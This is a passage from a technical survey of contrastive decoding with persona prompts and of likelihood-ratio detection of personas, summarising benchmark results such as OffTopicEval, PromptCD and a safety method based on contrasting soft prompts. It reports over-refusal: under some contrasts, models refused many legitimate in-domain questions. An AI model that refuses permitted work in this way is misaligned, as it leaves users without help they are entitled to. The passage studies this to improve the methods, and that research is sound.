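The readability results give clearer evidence of the same problem. With ordinary prompting, one of the two prompts for an 18-year-old produced text within one grade of the target (grade 12) in four of the five models. At weight 2, those four models wrote at grades 8.4 to 10.4. An 18-year-old writes more simply than the assistant, so the ratio favours simple words, and it keeps favouring them after the text has reached the right level. The contrast therefore moves the text away from the assistant's style even when this also moves it away from an 18-year-old's.

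### Two references on one benchmark

Dong and colleagues ran OffTopicEval with both the default reference and an explicit negative prompt, keeping the target prompt the same, so the two references can be compared directly. Their example of the negative prompt describes "an overly helpful assistant" that answers every question regardless of its role. Each table cell gives the percentage without contrast, then with the default reference, then with the negative prompt, using weight 2 for both references. The adversarial questions are out-of-domain questions designed to trick the model into answering.

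| Model | In-domain questions accepted | Out-of-domain questions refused | Adversarial questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 25.1 / 76.1 | 65.5 / 86.0 / 54.2 | 35.1 / 62.2 / 24.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8 / 75.0 / 92.9 | 33.1 / 59.2 / 46.5 | 44.7 / 67.3 / 35.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4 / 73.1 / 93.6 | 51.9 / 78.6 / 64.6 | 17.7 / 43.2 / 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 / 43.9 / 97.1 | 17.9 / 80.7 / 55.3 | 1.4 / 30.4 / 3.5 |
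| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3 / 61.0 / 93.8 | 50.3 / 77.2 / 54.0 | 13.5 / 29.9 / 12.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B shows the trade-off most clearly. With the default reference, it refused 80.7% of out-of-domain questions but accepted only 43.9% of in-domain questions. With the explicit negative prompt, it accepted 97.1% of in-domain questions and refused 55.3% of out-of-domain ones.

The paper's text doesn't always match these figures. It describes in-domain acceptance under the default reference as stable or even rising, but in the main results acceptance fell in all five models. A later passage acknowledges the over-refusal. The paper also presents adversarial questions as a particular strength of the explicit negative prompt, but with that prompt four models refused fewer of those questions than they did without contrast, and the fifth model's refusal rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.5%.

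The same weight can have a stronger effect with one reference prompt than with another, so it is fairer to compare runs with similar refusal rates. Qwen-2.5-14B refused 46.5% of ordinary out-of-domain questions both with the default reference at weight 1 and with the explicit one at weight 2. In these runs, it accepted more in-domain questions with the explicit reference (92.9%, compared with 83.8% for the default) but refused fewer adversarial questions (35.1%, compared with 56.5%).

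One plausible explanation is that the default prompt doesn't mention roles or limits, so the contrast amplifies a general tendency to refuse along with the intended restriction. The explicit negative prompt is also about roles and answering, so subtracting it may cancel some of that tendency. Dong and colleagues don't test this. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the explicit contrast even reduced ordinary out-of-domain refusals from 65.5% to 54.2%, so subtracting a prompt that names the unwanted behaviour doesn't necessarily remove that behaviour.

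### Five wordings of the same request

Dong and colleagues also tested how much the wording of the target prompt matters when the request stays the same. They wrote the IFEval constraints in five ways, including a numbered list, a terse set of rules and a version with capitals such as "DO NOT". These are the strict accuracies for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Version | Without contrast, % | With contrast at weight 1, % |
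|---|---|---|
| V0 | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| V1 | 56.8 | 68.6 |
| V2 | 57.6 | 65.7 |
| V3 | 62.5 | 66.9 |
| V4 | 62.6 | 67.0 |

The gap between the best and worst wording shrank from 7.0 points to 3.6. The paper's text reports gains of 5.4 to 7.2 points, but the gains in its table vary much more, from 1.2 for V0 to more than 11 for V1. V1 went from worst to best and V0 from best to worst, so choosing the wording that worked best as an ordinary prompt would have been a mistake here.

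The readability test gave a similar result with more models. At weight 0, a detailed prompt for a 12-year-old child gave text 2.7 to 4.6 grades simpler than a prompt for a "12-year-old middle school student", although their targets were only one grade apart. At weight 2, the difference was 0.2 to 2.1 grades. In these tests, the contrast seems to make results less sensitive to the phrasing of the target. Neither test varied the phrasing of the default prompt, which enters the ratio just as directly.

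### Hand-written opposites

If a default prompt leaves too many differences in the ratio, an alternative is to use two prompts that differ only in the behaviour they ask for. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (2024) used an "expert" and an "adversarial" prompt for each quality to be controlled, and sampled from the ratio between the model's predictions under the two, with a constraint that excluded some tokens. *PromptCD* calls such pairs polarity prompts. Its positive prompt for sticking to a supplied text is "Please answer the question faithfully based on the provided context." The negative prompt asks for an answer "based on your own parametric knowledge", meaning what the model learned in training. The two prompts share a topic, a tone and most of their form.

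Even so, the two prompts don't have opposite effects. *PromptCD* used passages with false statements, so that the passage's answer conflicted with the one the model remembered. The positive prompt greatly raised the probability of the passage's answer and barely changed that of the remembered answer, while the negative prompt raised the probability of the remembered answer and had little effect on the passage's. In one case, a passage stated that the official language of France is English. Adding the passage and the positive prompt raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1, still 0.5 below that of "French", a gap that a contrast penalising "French" can close.

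The method uses Zhong and colleagues' form of the rule with a strength γ of 0.5 in the main experiments, which corresponds to a weight of 1. On questions with altered passages from the Natural Questions dataset, the share of answers that matched the passage rose from 43.4% to 76.0% for Llama 2 7B and from 46.2% to 86.2% for Mistral 7B.

Much of this gain comes from better prompting. An existing prompt that presents the passage as someone's opinion reached 74.6% and 73.4% without any contrast, so the contrast may have added little for Llama 2 and more for Mistral. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast, because the opinion prompt differs from *PromptCD*'s positive prompt. The ablation on Llama 2 tests γ at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.5 does best for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A run at γ = 0 would have shown what the positive prompt achieves by itself.

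The same method improved other behaviours by varying amounts. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the single-answer format of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 32.0% to 49.2%, and the rate of safe responses to adversarial requests rose from 12.2% to 95.3%. For Mistral, the safe-response rate reached only 38.7%. Running both prompts made each token take 1.65 to 1.79 times as long.

*PromptCD* also needs a plausibility cutoff, set at a fraction of the top token's probability under the positive prompt. Without the cutoff, the share of outputs containing either of the two candidate answers fell from 77.8% to 30.7% for Llama 2 and from 89.8% to 62.4% for Qwen 2.5. Even under two carefully matched prompts, the model evidently assigns different probabilities to many tokens unrelated to the behaviour.

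### Optimised opposites

Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, the method in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses an optimiser to produce both prompts. They are soft prompts, lists of numbers that replace word embeddings and need not correspond to any words. The optimiser starts the safeguarding prompt from a standard safe system prompt, and the adversarial prompt from a version of it that uses antonyms and includes an order to follow every instruction.

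The training data came from 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions, each with three responses from a model without safety training. The optimiser adjusts the safeguarding prompt to make refusals of unsafe instructions more likely and compliance less likely, and does the reverse for the adversarial prompt. Both prompts also have to keep ordinary responses to the safe instructions likely. This last requirement should reduce confounds, because it pushes the two distributions together wherever safety isn't at issue. The procedure takes a few minutes of GPU time per model and doesn't change the model's weights.

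Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the adversarial prompt's predictions from the safeguarding prompt's, again in Zhong and colleagues' form. Across seven models and five sets of 100 harmful requests, the average rate of harmless responses was 71.4% with the hand-written safe prompt alone. Contrasting that prompt with no system prompt raised the rate to 85.4%, and contrasting it with a hand-written opposite raised it to 84.4%, so the opposite was no better than leaving the prompt out. The optimised pair reached 92.4%. It helped weak models most. Bloom-7b's rate rose from 56.2% with the hand-written pair to 75.6%, while Vicuna-13b's stayed at 97.2%.

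Zhang and colleagues swap prompts in and out of the pair, so we can see which of the two matters. The table shows their harmless rates for two models without safety training, averaged over three of the sets of requests.

| Starting prompt | Subtracted prompt | Llama-2-uncensored, % | Llama-3-uncensored, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| hand-written safe | hand-written opposite | 82.3 | 86.0 |
| hand-written safe | optimised adversarial | 83.7 | 90.3 |
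| optimised safeguarding | hand-written opposite | 88.0 | 97.7 |
| optimised safeguarding | optimised adversarial | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| none | optimised adversarial | 17.3 | 17.3 |

Optimising only the subtracted prompt added 1.4 and 4.3 points, compared with 5.7 and 11.7 for optimising only the starting prompt. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the strong contrast between the two prompts, and on Llama 2 optimising both added more than the two separate gains combined. But the larger share of the gain came from describing the wanted behaviour better in the starting prompt, which would help even without subtraction.

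The bottom row is the most relevant to removing a persona by subtraction alone. With no safe prompt to start from, subtracting the optimised adversarial prompt left more than four-fifths of the responses harmful. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two distributions differed little because both were already unsafe.

### When the model declines the persona

All of this assumes that the model takes on the persona to some degree. Even a very weak effect can give a useful ratio. Qwen-2.5-14B's maths results hardly changed when it was told to be a weak student, but amplifying the small difference in its probabilities made it answer like one. If the model declines the role, however, p1 describes a model refusing a request instead of one playing the persona.

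Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.70 under the reference prompt. If a villain prompt lowers this to 0.20, refusing has a persona ratio of 0.29 and complying has a ratio of 2.67. Subtraction with a weight of 1 then raises the chance of refusal to 0.96, as intended. But safety training may make the model refuse with probability 0.95 in response to the villain prompt itself. Refusing then has a ratio of 1.36 and complying has a ratio of 0.17, so the same subtraction lowers the chance of refusal to 0.22, the opposite of the intended effect.

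The implicit classifier fails in the same way. It treats an apology as evidence for a villain and may treat villainous text as evidence against one, because the distribution labelled "villain" gives such text little probability.

This reversal doesn't always happen. *PromptCD* made safety-trained chat models safer with hand-written pairs, so its negative prompts presumably produced something other than refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that their optimised adversarial prompt elicited more harmful responses than the hand-written opposite prompt, which suggests that a prompt describing a behaviour can produce much less of it than the description calls for. But that comparison used models without safety training. On the two safety-trained models they tested, the harmless rate was already between 98% and 100%, too high to show whether an optimised prompt can overcome a model's tendency to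 decline.

The simplest check is to generate text under the persona prompt alone and read it before computing any ratios. This catches open refusals, but a model may also adopt the villain role in name and play it mildly. The ratio then reflects only that mild behavior, so subtraction removes nothing worse.

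## How well does the ratio detect a persona in finished text?

Testing whether the ratio detects a persona in text from another source, such as a reply a person wrote, requires texts whose labels are already known. Reading samples generated with the persona prompt shows only whether the prompt produces the persona.

### Scores and the ROC curve

The natural score for a text is the sum of its log-ratios:

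score(text) = Σ (log p1(token) − log p0(token)) = log p1(text) − log p0(text)

To compute the ratio, a program runs the model over the finished text twice, once after each prompt, and records the probability the model gives each token in the text. Texts with a ratio above some threshold count as the persona's.

A lower threshold catches more of the flatterers' texts but also flags more of everyone else's. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share caught against the share wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a random text by a flatterer scores higher than a random text by someone else, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no prior, but it can't show whether the scores give correct probabilities.

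In the four-word example, a word drawn under the flatterer prompt has a 0.68 probability of scoring higher than one drawn under the reference prompt. For texts of 20 independently drawn words, the probability rises to about 0.99.

This success follows from how the test texts were made. The average log-ratio is 0.22 for words drawn under the flatterer prompt and −0.24 for words drawn under the reference. For any two prompts, the average is at least zero under the persona prompt and at most zero under the reference. Neyman and Pearson also proved that if the texts come from p1 and p0, no other test catches more of the persona's texts at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio would detect a prompt about cheese in the same way. So when the same model writes the test texts under the same two prompts, a high AUC shows that the prompts produce different writing, but not that the difference is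 flattery.

### A fair test

A sound test therefore needs text written by humans and labeled by people who haven't seen the scores. For flattery, one could collect a few hundred plans and find or commission a flattering reply and an honest reply to each. Because both replies address the same plan, the ratio can't succeed just because flatterers in the sample discuss start-ups and critics discuss tax. One can also count how often the flattering reply scores higher than the honest reply to the same plan.

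The honest replies should include difficult cases, such as sincere praise for a good plan or a warning that uses the word "flattery" without flattering anyone. Model-written text is still worth testing, preferably from several models, but its AUC should be reported in a separate column.

Because the score sums the log-ratio over tokens, it will partly measure length if the flattering replies are longer and the log-ratio averages slightly above zero on ordinary prose. Comparing replies of similar length avoids this. Dividing the score by the number of tokens, as GeDi does, also helps, but it departs from Bayes' rule.

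An evaluation should test several paraphrases of each prompt, perhaps ten, and report the results for each one, since an AUC of 0.8 means little if another wording gives 0.6. It should also compare the ratio with the obvious baseline, which is to show the same model the text, ask whether it flatters the user, and use the probability of "yes" as the score. The baseline takes one run instead of two, so there is little reason to use the ratio as a detector if it only matches the baseline.

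No published study seems to run this test on a pair of persona prompts. The closest method in form is *SPADE* (2026), which separates AI-generated from human-written text by comparing a text's log-probability under two prompts and applying a threshold. One of the datasets it describes is well matched, pairing each of 2,384 human texts with an AI text from each of nine model families. But *SPADE* uses soft prompts optimised for this purpose, so its success wouldn't show that a sentence such as "You are a Sycophancy assistant." can also work.

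### Scoring text against a described label

There is more evidence on ordinary classification, where the hypotheses are labels such as "positive review". *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) compares two directions of prediction. The direct method shows the model a review, such as "A three-hour cinema master class", and compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" as continuations. The channel method puts each label first and compares the probabilities of the review. With two labels, the sign of the summed log-ratio decides which label it chooses, so it is the Bayes' rule classifier with equal priors and a rival persona as the reference.

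They also tested a corrected direct method, which divides each label's probability by its probability after an empty input. This stops a label from winning just because it is a common phrase. The table shows some of their results for GPT-2 Large without labelled examples. Each cell gives the average accuracy over four wordings of the labels, then the accuracy of the worst one.

| Task | Labels | Direct, % | Corrected direct, % | Channel, % |
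|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 63.0 / 51.1 | 80.3 / 76.9 | 77.1 / 74.8 |
| Electronics reviews (CR) | 2 | 59.2 / 50.0 | 77.9 / 69.7 | 65.8 / 60.2 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 4 | 59.8 / 47.8 | 59.9 / 44.0 | 61.8 / 59.7 |
| Question topics (Yahoo) | 10 | 20.7 / 17.8 | 35.3 / 28.7 | 48.7 / 48.1 |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 14 | 32.3 / 18.6 | 37.6 / 30.4 | 51.4 / 42.7 |

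The channel method does best at classifying topics, and its worst prompt wording often does much better than the direct method's worst. On the two-way review tasks, which most resemble a persona contrast, the corrected direct method does better. With 16 labelled examples, however, the best channel method beat the best direct one by 3.1 points on average and by 7.2 points in the worst case.

These results also bear on the idea of one joint distribution behind both prompts. If P is such a distribution, then for any text x and label c

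P(c | x) / P(c) = P(x | c) / P(x)

The corrected direct method approximates the left side and the channel method uses the right side, so both should choose the same label. But their accuracies on the electronics reviews differ by 12 points, so they often choose different labels. An empty input measures P(c) only roughly, but GPT-2's predictions in the two directions don't seem to come from one consistent distribution.

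Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023), in *GEN-Z*, improved the channel method by describing the labels more fully. Instead of "hate speech", a prompt might read "This Reddit post contains hate speech about race". They also used up to ten paraphrases per label and added the text's probabilities:

p(text | label) ∝ Σ p(text | paraphrase i)

These are probabilities of whole texts, so a paraphrase that raises the log-probability by 5 counts about 148 times as much as each of the others. In practice, the best-fitting paraphrase therefore contributes most of the sum. With a persona prompt, the same formula could give both p1 and p0.

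With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this method gave the best result on 14 of 17 datasets when compared with eight alternatives. Results were scored by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and then averages over the classes. The method scored 91.7 on film reviews, compared with 75.7 for the best version of asking for the label, and 62.6 on a hate speech dataset, compared with 38.7. Paraphrases accounted for part of the gain, since a single description with the same context scored 87.1 on the film reviews and 55.8 on the hate speech. Asking for the label did better on a dataset of emotions, scoring 37.8 to the method's 32.7.

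All these texts came from people, so the ratio can detect some properties of human writing. But sentiment is usually explicit in a review's wording. The models also had no training to follow instructions. Kumar and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models, arguing that their training makes them mainly classifiers and unsuitable for scoring text in this direction. They didn't test this claim, but persona prompts are mostly used with instruction-tuned models, so the gains may not carry over.

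### Inferring the strength of a context

Later work also uses the contrast to measure how strongly a text reflects a context. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) starts from the amplifying rule, with λ as the weight. At λ = 0 the model writes under a context such as "I am a toddler", and at λ = −1 it writes without that context. The paper then reverses the calculation, finding the λ that makes a finished text most probable.

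Setting the derivative of the text's log-probability to zero shows what this measures. The best λ is the one at which

Σ log-ratio of each actual token = Σ average log-ratio at that position under weight λ

In the four-word example, the average log-ratio is −0.24 at λ = −1, 0.22 at λ = 0 and 0.50 at λ = 1, so a text of such words that averages 0.50 per word is as flattering as the amplified model's writing. Where the two prompts give every possible next token the same probability, the log-ratio is zero. A stretch of such text leaves λ unchanged but lowers a score averaged over all tokens. λ is therefore a better measure of strength than the average when texts differ in how much opportunity they give the trait to appear.

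He and colleagues found that a single context can distort this calculation. "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes any text about science and mathematics more likely, whatever the speaker's ability. They recommend contrasting it with the opposite context, "I am of high STEM proficiency", which cancels the effect of the topic.

One test of the reversed calculation used hateful tweets that rely on irony and insinuation. For each target group, the method had to choose which of two or three implied statements a tweet expressed, such as "immigrants are taking over" or "immigrants are inferior". It picked the statement that made the tweet most probable at a fixed λ.

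| Target group | Possible statements | Context Steering, % correct | Asking a language model, % correct | People, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 2 | 82 | 50 | 88 |
| Immigrants | 3 | 47 | 37 | 64 |
| Muslims | 2 | 60.5 | 62 | 63 |

For one group, the contrast did far better than asking the model directly. It did moderately better for another and slightly worse for the third. Even people reached only 63% on the tweets about Muslims, so some labels are probably ambiguous. In a second test, the inferred λ matched three experts' ratings of how hateful the tweets were more closely than a language model's own ratings did. The experiment is the closest available evidence on human writing with short, hand-written prompts. But because every tweet was hateful, it tested whether the contrast could identify the kind of hate, not whether it could separate hateful tweets from harmless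 ones.

### Asking the model directly

The standard form of the competing method comes from Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, who also used a prompt contrast to steer text. For self-diagnosis, they put a text in quotation marks, asked "Does the above text contain a threat?" or a similar question, and computed

p(trait | text) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The test covered six attributes, including threats, profanity and general toxicity. For each one, it used the 10,000 GPT-2 sentences that Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated most likely to have the attribute and the 10,000 it rated least likely. The smallest model did no better than chance. GPT2-XL averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, reached 87.3%.

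The selection left out sentences with middling ratings, which made the task easier. The labels are also imperfect, since an earlier study found a correlation of only 0.65 between Perspective API's toxicity scores and human judgements. Changing single words in the template made little difference, but removing "Question:" and "Answer:" made almost all the models perform much worse. Both T5 models also did worse when the question described toxicity in other words or didn't describe it at all.

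Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested self-diagnosis on harder negatives. They used BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose stereotypes. In one item, a woman and a man have both missed a lot of work, and the question is whose job is suffering because of family obligations. Answering "the woman" is biased because the passage gives no grounds for it. Another version says that the man's child needed extra care, so "the man" is correct. When asked whether the answer is biased, a model that understands bias should say "Yes" in the first case and "No" in the second.

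The models answered "Yes" to nearly everything. These are the rates for items about physical appearance, with the original question and four rewordings of it:

| Wording | Llama2-7B-Chat, biased / unbiased, % | Mistral-7B-Instruct, biased / unbiased, % | GPT-3.5-Turbo, biased / unbiased, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 / 96.6 | 90.5 / 85.7 | 89.2 / 78.9 |
| 1 | 99.6 / 99.7 | 93.4 / 87.8 | 87.1 / 79.8 |
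| 2 | 99.6 / 92.6 | 78.7 / 71.7 | 89.3 / 59.5 |
| 3 | 89.0 / 92.6 | 91.8 / 87.4 | 89.3 / 80.8 |
| 4 | 96.7 / 95.2 | 91.4 / 89.8 | 89.3 / 85.5 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models react to words associated with bias. A high rate of "Yes" doesn't by itself prevent good detection, since Schick and colleagues chose their threshold on separate examples and could have set it at 0.98, and the AUC depends only on how the scores rank the examples. But the averages are close together, and for Llama 2 they are in the wrong order under two of the wordings, so a good ranking would be surprising.

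The persona ratio might fail on the same items. A prompt that asks the model to write as a bigot presumably raises the probability of any sentence about women and family duties, including accurate ones. Nobody seems to have run the ratio on BBQ in this way, so the results weaken the case for the competitor but don't show that the ratio does better.

### Claims of authorship

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* studies the related question of whether a model playing a character can recognise that character's writing. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played 22 personas, from librarian to dragon, and wrote one-sentence summaries of the same 30 news articles under each, so the topics match across personas. The model then read each summary under every persona prompt, and under no persona, and answered whether it had written the summary.

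When the model was asked, in character as a persona, whether a summary was its own, it claimed that persona's summaries with an average probability of 0.78, and on average no other persona claimed them more readily. But as the pirate it claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, while as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with probability only 0.30. Asking this question is therefore an unreliable way to tell two personas apart.

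The study compares these claims with the model's uncertainty as it reads. For each persona's summaries, it takes the average entropy of the next-token distribution under the default Assistant and subtracts the average entropy under the persona that wrote them. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The Assistant claimed the summaries less often when this gap was larger, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 personas. The log-ratio itself, averaged over a persona's own text, was large for the dragon and the pirate and near zero for the librarian and the professor. It correlated at 0.73 with the distance between the persona's and the Assistant's internal activations.

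Comparison with the Assistant best predicted the claims of the eight most distinctive characters, even when a third persona had written the text. For seven of the eight, the Assistant ranked among the three best of 23 reference personas. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* tentatively interprets this as an implicit likelihood-ratio test against the Assistant.

This gives some support for using a default assistant prompt as the reference when the persona is flamboyant, but the evidence for detection is indirect. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before a token appears, while the log-ratio depends on which token appeared. The correlations are also between persona averages, so they are little evidence about single texts, and they predict the model's claims rather than the true author. The near-zero log-ratios for the librarian and the professor suggest that quiet personas would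 be hard to detect even in the model's own writing.

### The caricature and the trait

A model prompted to flatter may write a caricature, full of exclamation marks and words like "brilliant", while a human flatterer may just ask an admiring question. The ratio could detect the model's flattery almost perfectly and still miss the human's. The reviews and tweets above can't show whether this happens, because their labels describe what a text says, while a personality trait belongs to the author and may leave little trace in any one text.

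*A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) measures the two kinds of recognition separately for personas modelled on real people, each with a biography as its system prompt. One classifier predicts which of 17 personas gave an answer, and another predicts whether a text came from a persona or the real person. Across the personas, success on the two tasks was not significantly correlated (rank correlation −0.17). With so few personas, the test could easily miss a moderate relationship, but the result gives no evidence that more distinctive personas are also more faithful.

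Personality traits are difficult to detect in people's own writing by asking a language model. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) had five language models judge whether a text showed each of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The texts were 2,467 student-style essays written as a stream of consciousness, the Facebook updates of about 250 people, and 14,221 Reddit posts with a median length of 25 words. Only 13 of the 135 combinations of model, prompt, dataset and trait reached an F1 of 0.5 both for texts with the trait and for texts without it. Random guessing on balanced data gives an F1 of about 0.5.

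Adding detailed descriptions of the trait to the prompt made the models more likely to report it, whether or not it was there. Systems built for this task before large language models typically score around 0.6 on such data, so much of the difficulty probably lies in the texts. The signal would be just as faint for the ratio, though it might still do better than a yes-or-no answer by adding up weak evidence from hundreds of words. But a high AUC on text written by a model playing an extravert would be no reason to expect a high AUC on text written by real extraverts.

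### Fading over a long dialogue

The signal also depends on how far into a conversation the text appears. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, and others consisted of ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans. The models drifted out of character in both kinds of dialogue, but faster when they had tasks to do. Larger models stayed in character better.

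To see what the models were reverting to, Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a data-mining tool to find patterns, or sets of words, that distinguished a character's answers from those the same model gave without a persona. One pattern for Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, was "Magnificent". After the full dialogue, the tool found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%). The characters' patterns became rarer, and those of the model without a persona became more common.

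The mixture reading also predicts a shrinking log-ratio, but because the reference prompt's predictions move towards the persona as the text reveals who is writing. In the experiment, the persona's writing moves towards the plain model's instead. The persona and the plain model each continued their own dialogue, so the experiment doesn't measure the ratio, which compares two prompts on the same text. Still, the ratio has little to detect in a late answer with few marks of the character, and a persona prompt 100,000 tokens back may hardly affect the predictions even if the answer is full of such marks.

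A single score for the whole conversation would hide this because strong evidence from the opening rounds stays in the sum, so the dialogue can still score as Gaston's long after the model has stopped playing him. Scoring each answer separately shows when the character fades. An answer may score low because it has lost the character or because the prompt is too far back to affect the model's predictions much. Scoring the answer again with only the prompt and the latest question before it helps to show which.

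## Can the classifier's probabilities be taken at face value?

A detector can rank texts perfectly and still give wrong probabilities. Suppose its log-odds for three replies are −1, 1 and 2, or probabilities of 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. Multiplying the log-odds by 10 keeps the order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the probabilities become 0.00005, 0.99995 and 0.999999998.

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, flatterers wrote 70% of the replies that a calibrated classifier gives a probability of 0.7. Picking out the ten most flattering replies only requires a good ranking. Deleting every reply with a probability above 0.95 also requires calibration, because whoever sets that threshold expects at most one deletion in 20 to be a mistake.

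### A 3% error over 200 tokens

Take a flatterer with a prior of 0.2, which is odds of 0.25, and a rival persona as the reference. The text is neutral, so its log-ratios should add up to zero and the posterior should stay at 0.2. But the prompts differ in some irrelevant way, and the log-ratio of each token in the text comes out 0.03 too high. This is a tiny error, like estimating a probability of 0.300 as 0.309. The errors add up in the logarithm:

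posterior odds = 0.25 × exp(0.03 × number of tokens)

| Tokens | Posterior odds | Stated probability of a flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 100.9 | 0.99 |

An error of −0.03 would instead take the probability down to 0.0006.

The errors are damaging because they all have the same sign. If they were independent and as often negative as positive, 200 of them would typically add up to about 0.4, because the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. The ranking would be unaffected if every text had 200 tokens and the same error per token, since every score would rise by 6.

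### Repeated evidence

Summing log-ratios along a text is exact even though the words are not independent, because each token's probability already takes all the earlier words into account. The sum is wrong only if the conditional probabilities are wrong.

Suppose half of all flatterers and a tenth of other writers use a certain catchphrase in every paragraph, and the rest never use it. The first appearance has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Every later appearance has a ratio of 1, because anyone who has used the phrase once is certain to use it again. After ten paragraphs the total ratio is still 5. A model that scored each paragraph without the earlier ones as context would multiply by 5 ten times and get almost 10 million.

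A prompted language model conditions on the earlier paragraphs, so it can discount repetitions, but it may not discount them by the right amount. Bigelow and colleagues measured a slow growth of evidence, which suggests that models discount repetitions at least partly.

The other main cause of error is that the model's word probabilities under the persona prompt may differ from those of real flatterers at every word, and these errors can add up over a long text. A wrong prior also makes the posterior wrong, but its effect on the log-odds doesn't grow with the text. Using 0.2 when the true share of flatterers is 0.01 raises the log-odds by 3.2, whether the reply has five words or 5,000.

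### Score inflation in authorship tests

Forensic linguists face the same problem when they assess whether a suspect wrote a disputed text. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) studies LambdaG, a method that sums log-ratios over tokens. LambdaG hides the topic by replacing content words with their parts of speech, so that "jumped over the moon" becomes "V over the N". It then fits a simple word-sequence model to the suspect's known writing and 30 more such models to sentences by other people. A token's score is its log-probability under the suspect's model minus its average log-probability under the others.

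On most corpora, texts by the suspect tended to score above zero and texts by others below it. But the sizes of the scores were implausible. They are base-10 logarithms, so a score of 4 means the text is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect wrote it. Many scores were between 50 and 100, and the largest was 3,321.84.

The field measures such errors with a cost computed from the likelihood ratio, LR:

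cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A system that always outputs a ratio of 1, meaning "no evidence either way", has a cost of 1. A single ratio of 10⁵⁰ for the wrong author adds 166 to the second sum. Earlier work that Barlow and colleagues cite found that the raw scores had a cost above 1 on every corpus, so taking them at face value was worse than always outputting 1.

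The standard remedy is to fit a slope and an intercept to the scores of labelled pairs. Barlow and colleagues compare it with two shortcuts that need no labels. One divides the score by the square root of the number of tokens. The other multiplies it by the number of words that occur exactly once in the text, divided by its total number of tokens, so repetitive texts lose more. The comparison covers 15 corpora and 13,146 pairs of texts. These are some of the costs, where lower is better:

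| Corpus | Fitted slope and intercept | Square root of length | Share of words used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.888 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| News articles | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.856 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.302 | 0.437 | 0.313 |
| Enron emails | 0.518 | 0.505 | 0.479 |
| Chat logs | 0.219 | 0.253 | 0.226 |

With every corpus weighted equally, the correction for repetition did at least as well as the fitted correction in 45.4% of tests, and the square root did so in 25.2%. The fitted correction did best on long texts. In some tests on a second set of emails, for example, its cost was below 0.005, while neither shortcut got below 0.04. But that set had only 40 labelled pairs for fitting, and in several other tests on it the fitted correction's cost was above 1.

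Barlow and colleagues suspect that LambdaG counts repeated habits as new evidence each time. They mention Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife in writing and used even more semicolons than she did. A method of this kind could treat the extra semicolons as stronger evidence that she wrote the text. The repetition correction's success fits this explanation, but they acknowledge that they have no proof of why it works. LambdaG uses at most the nine preceding tokens, and none from before the start of the sentence, so it cannot discount a repeated habit when the earlier use falls outside that context. The inflation should be milder for a language model that uses the whole text as context, although errors in the persona prompt's distribution would remain.

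### Dividing by length

In speech recognition, scores can be well calibrated for each frame of a recording but not when they are added together. *Calibration of Phone Likelihoods in Automatic Speech Recognition* (van Leeuwen and van Doremalen, 2016) uses a network that scores 42 classes of sound in every 10-millisecond frame. A speech sound lasts about 6 to 16 frames on average, and neighbouring frames are highly correlated. Adding the frames' log-likelihoods assumes that the frames are independent, an assumption that isn't needed when adding a language model's conditional log-probabilities.

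The summed scores had to be multiplied by about 0.16 to give good probabilities, so they overstated the evidence roughly sixfold. On one test set, correcting them with a slope and offsets from another set lowered the cross-entropy (an average penalty for giving the true sound a low probability) from 1.081 to 0.277. Averaging the frames instead of summing them gave 0.261 without any correction.

GeDi, which steers text by contrasting two control codes, averages too. Krause and colleagues start from the exact posterior for two classes and then raise each text probability to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and α is a scale learned in training. In log-odds, this gives

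log-odds = log prior odds + α × (sum of log-ratios / t)

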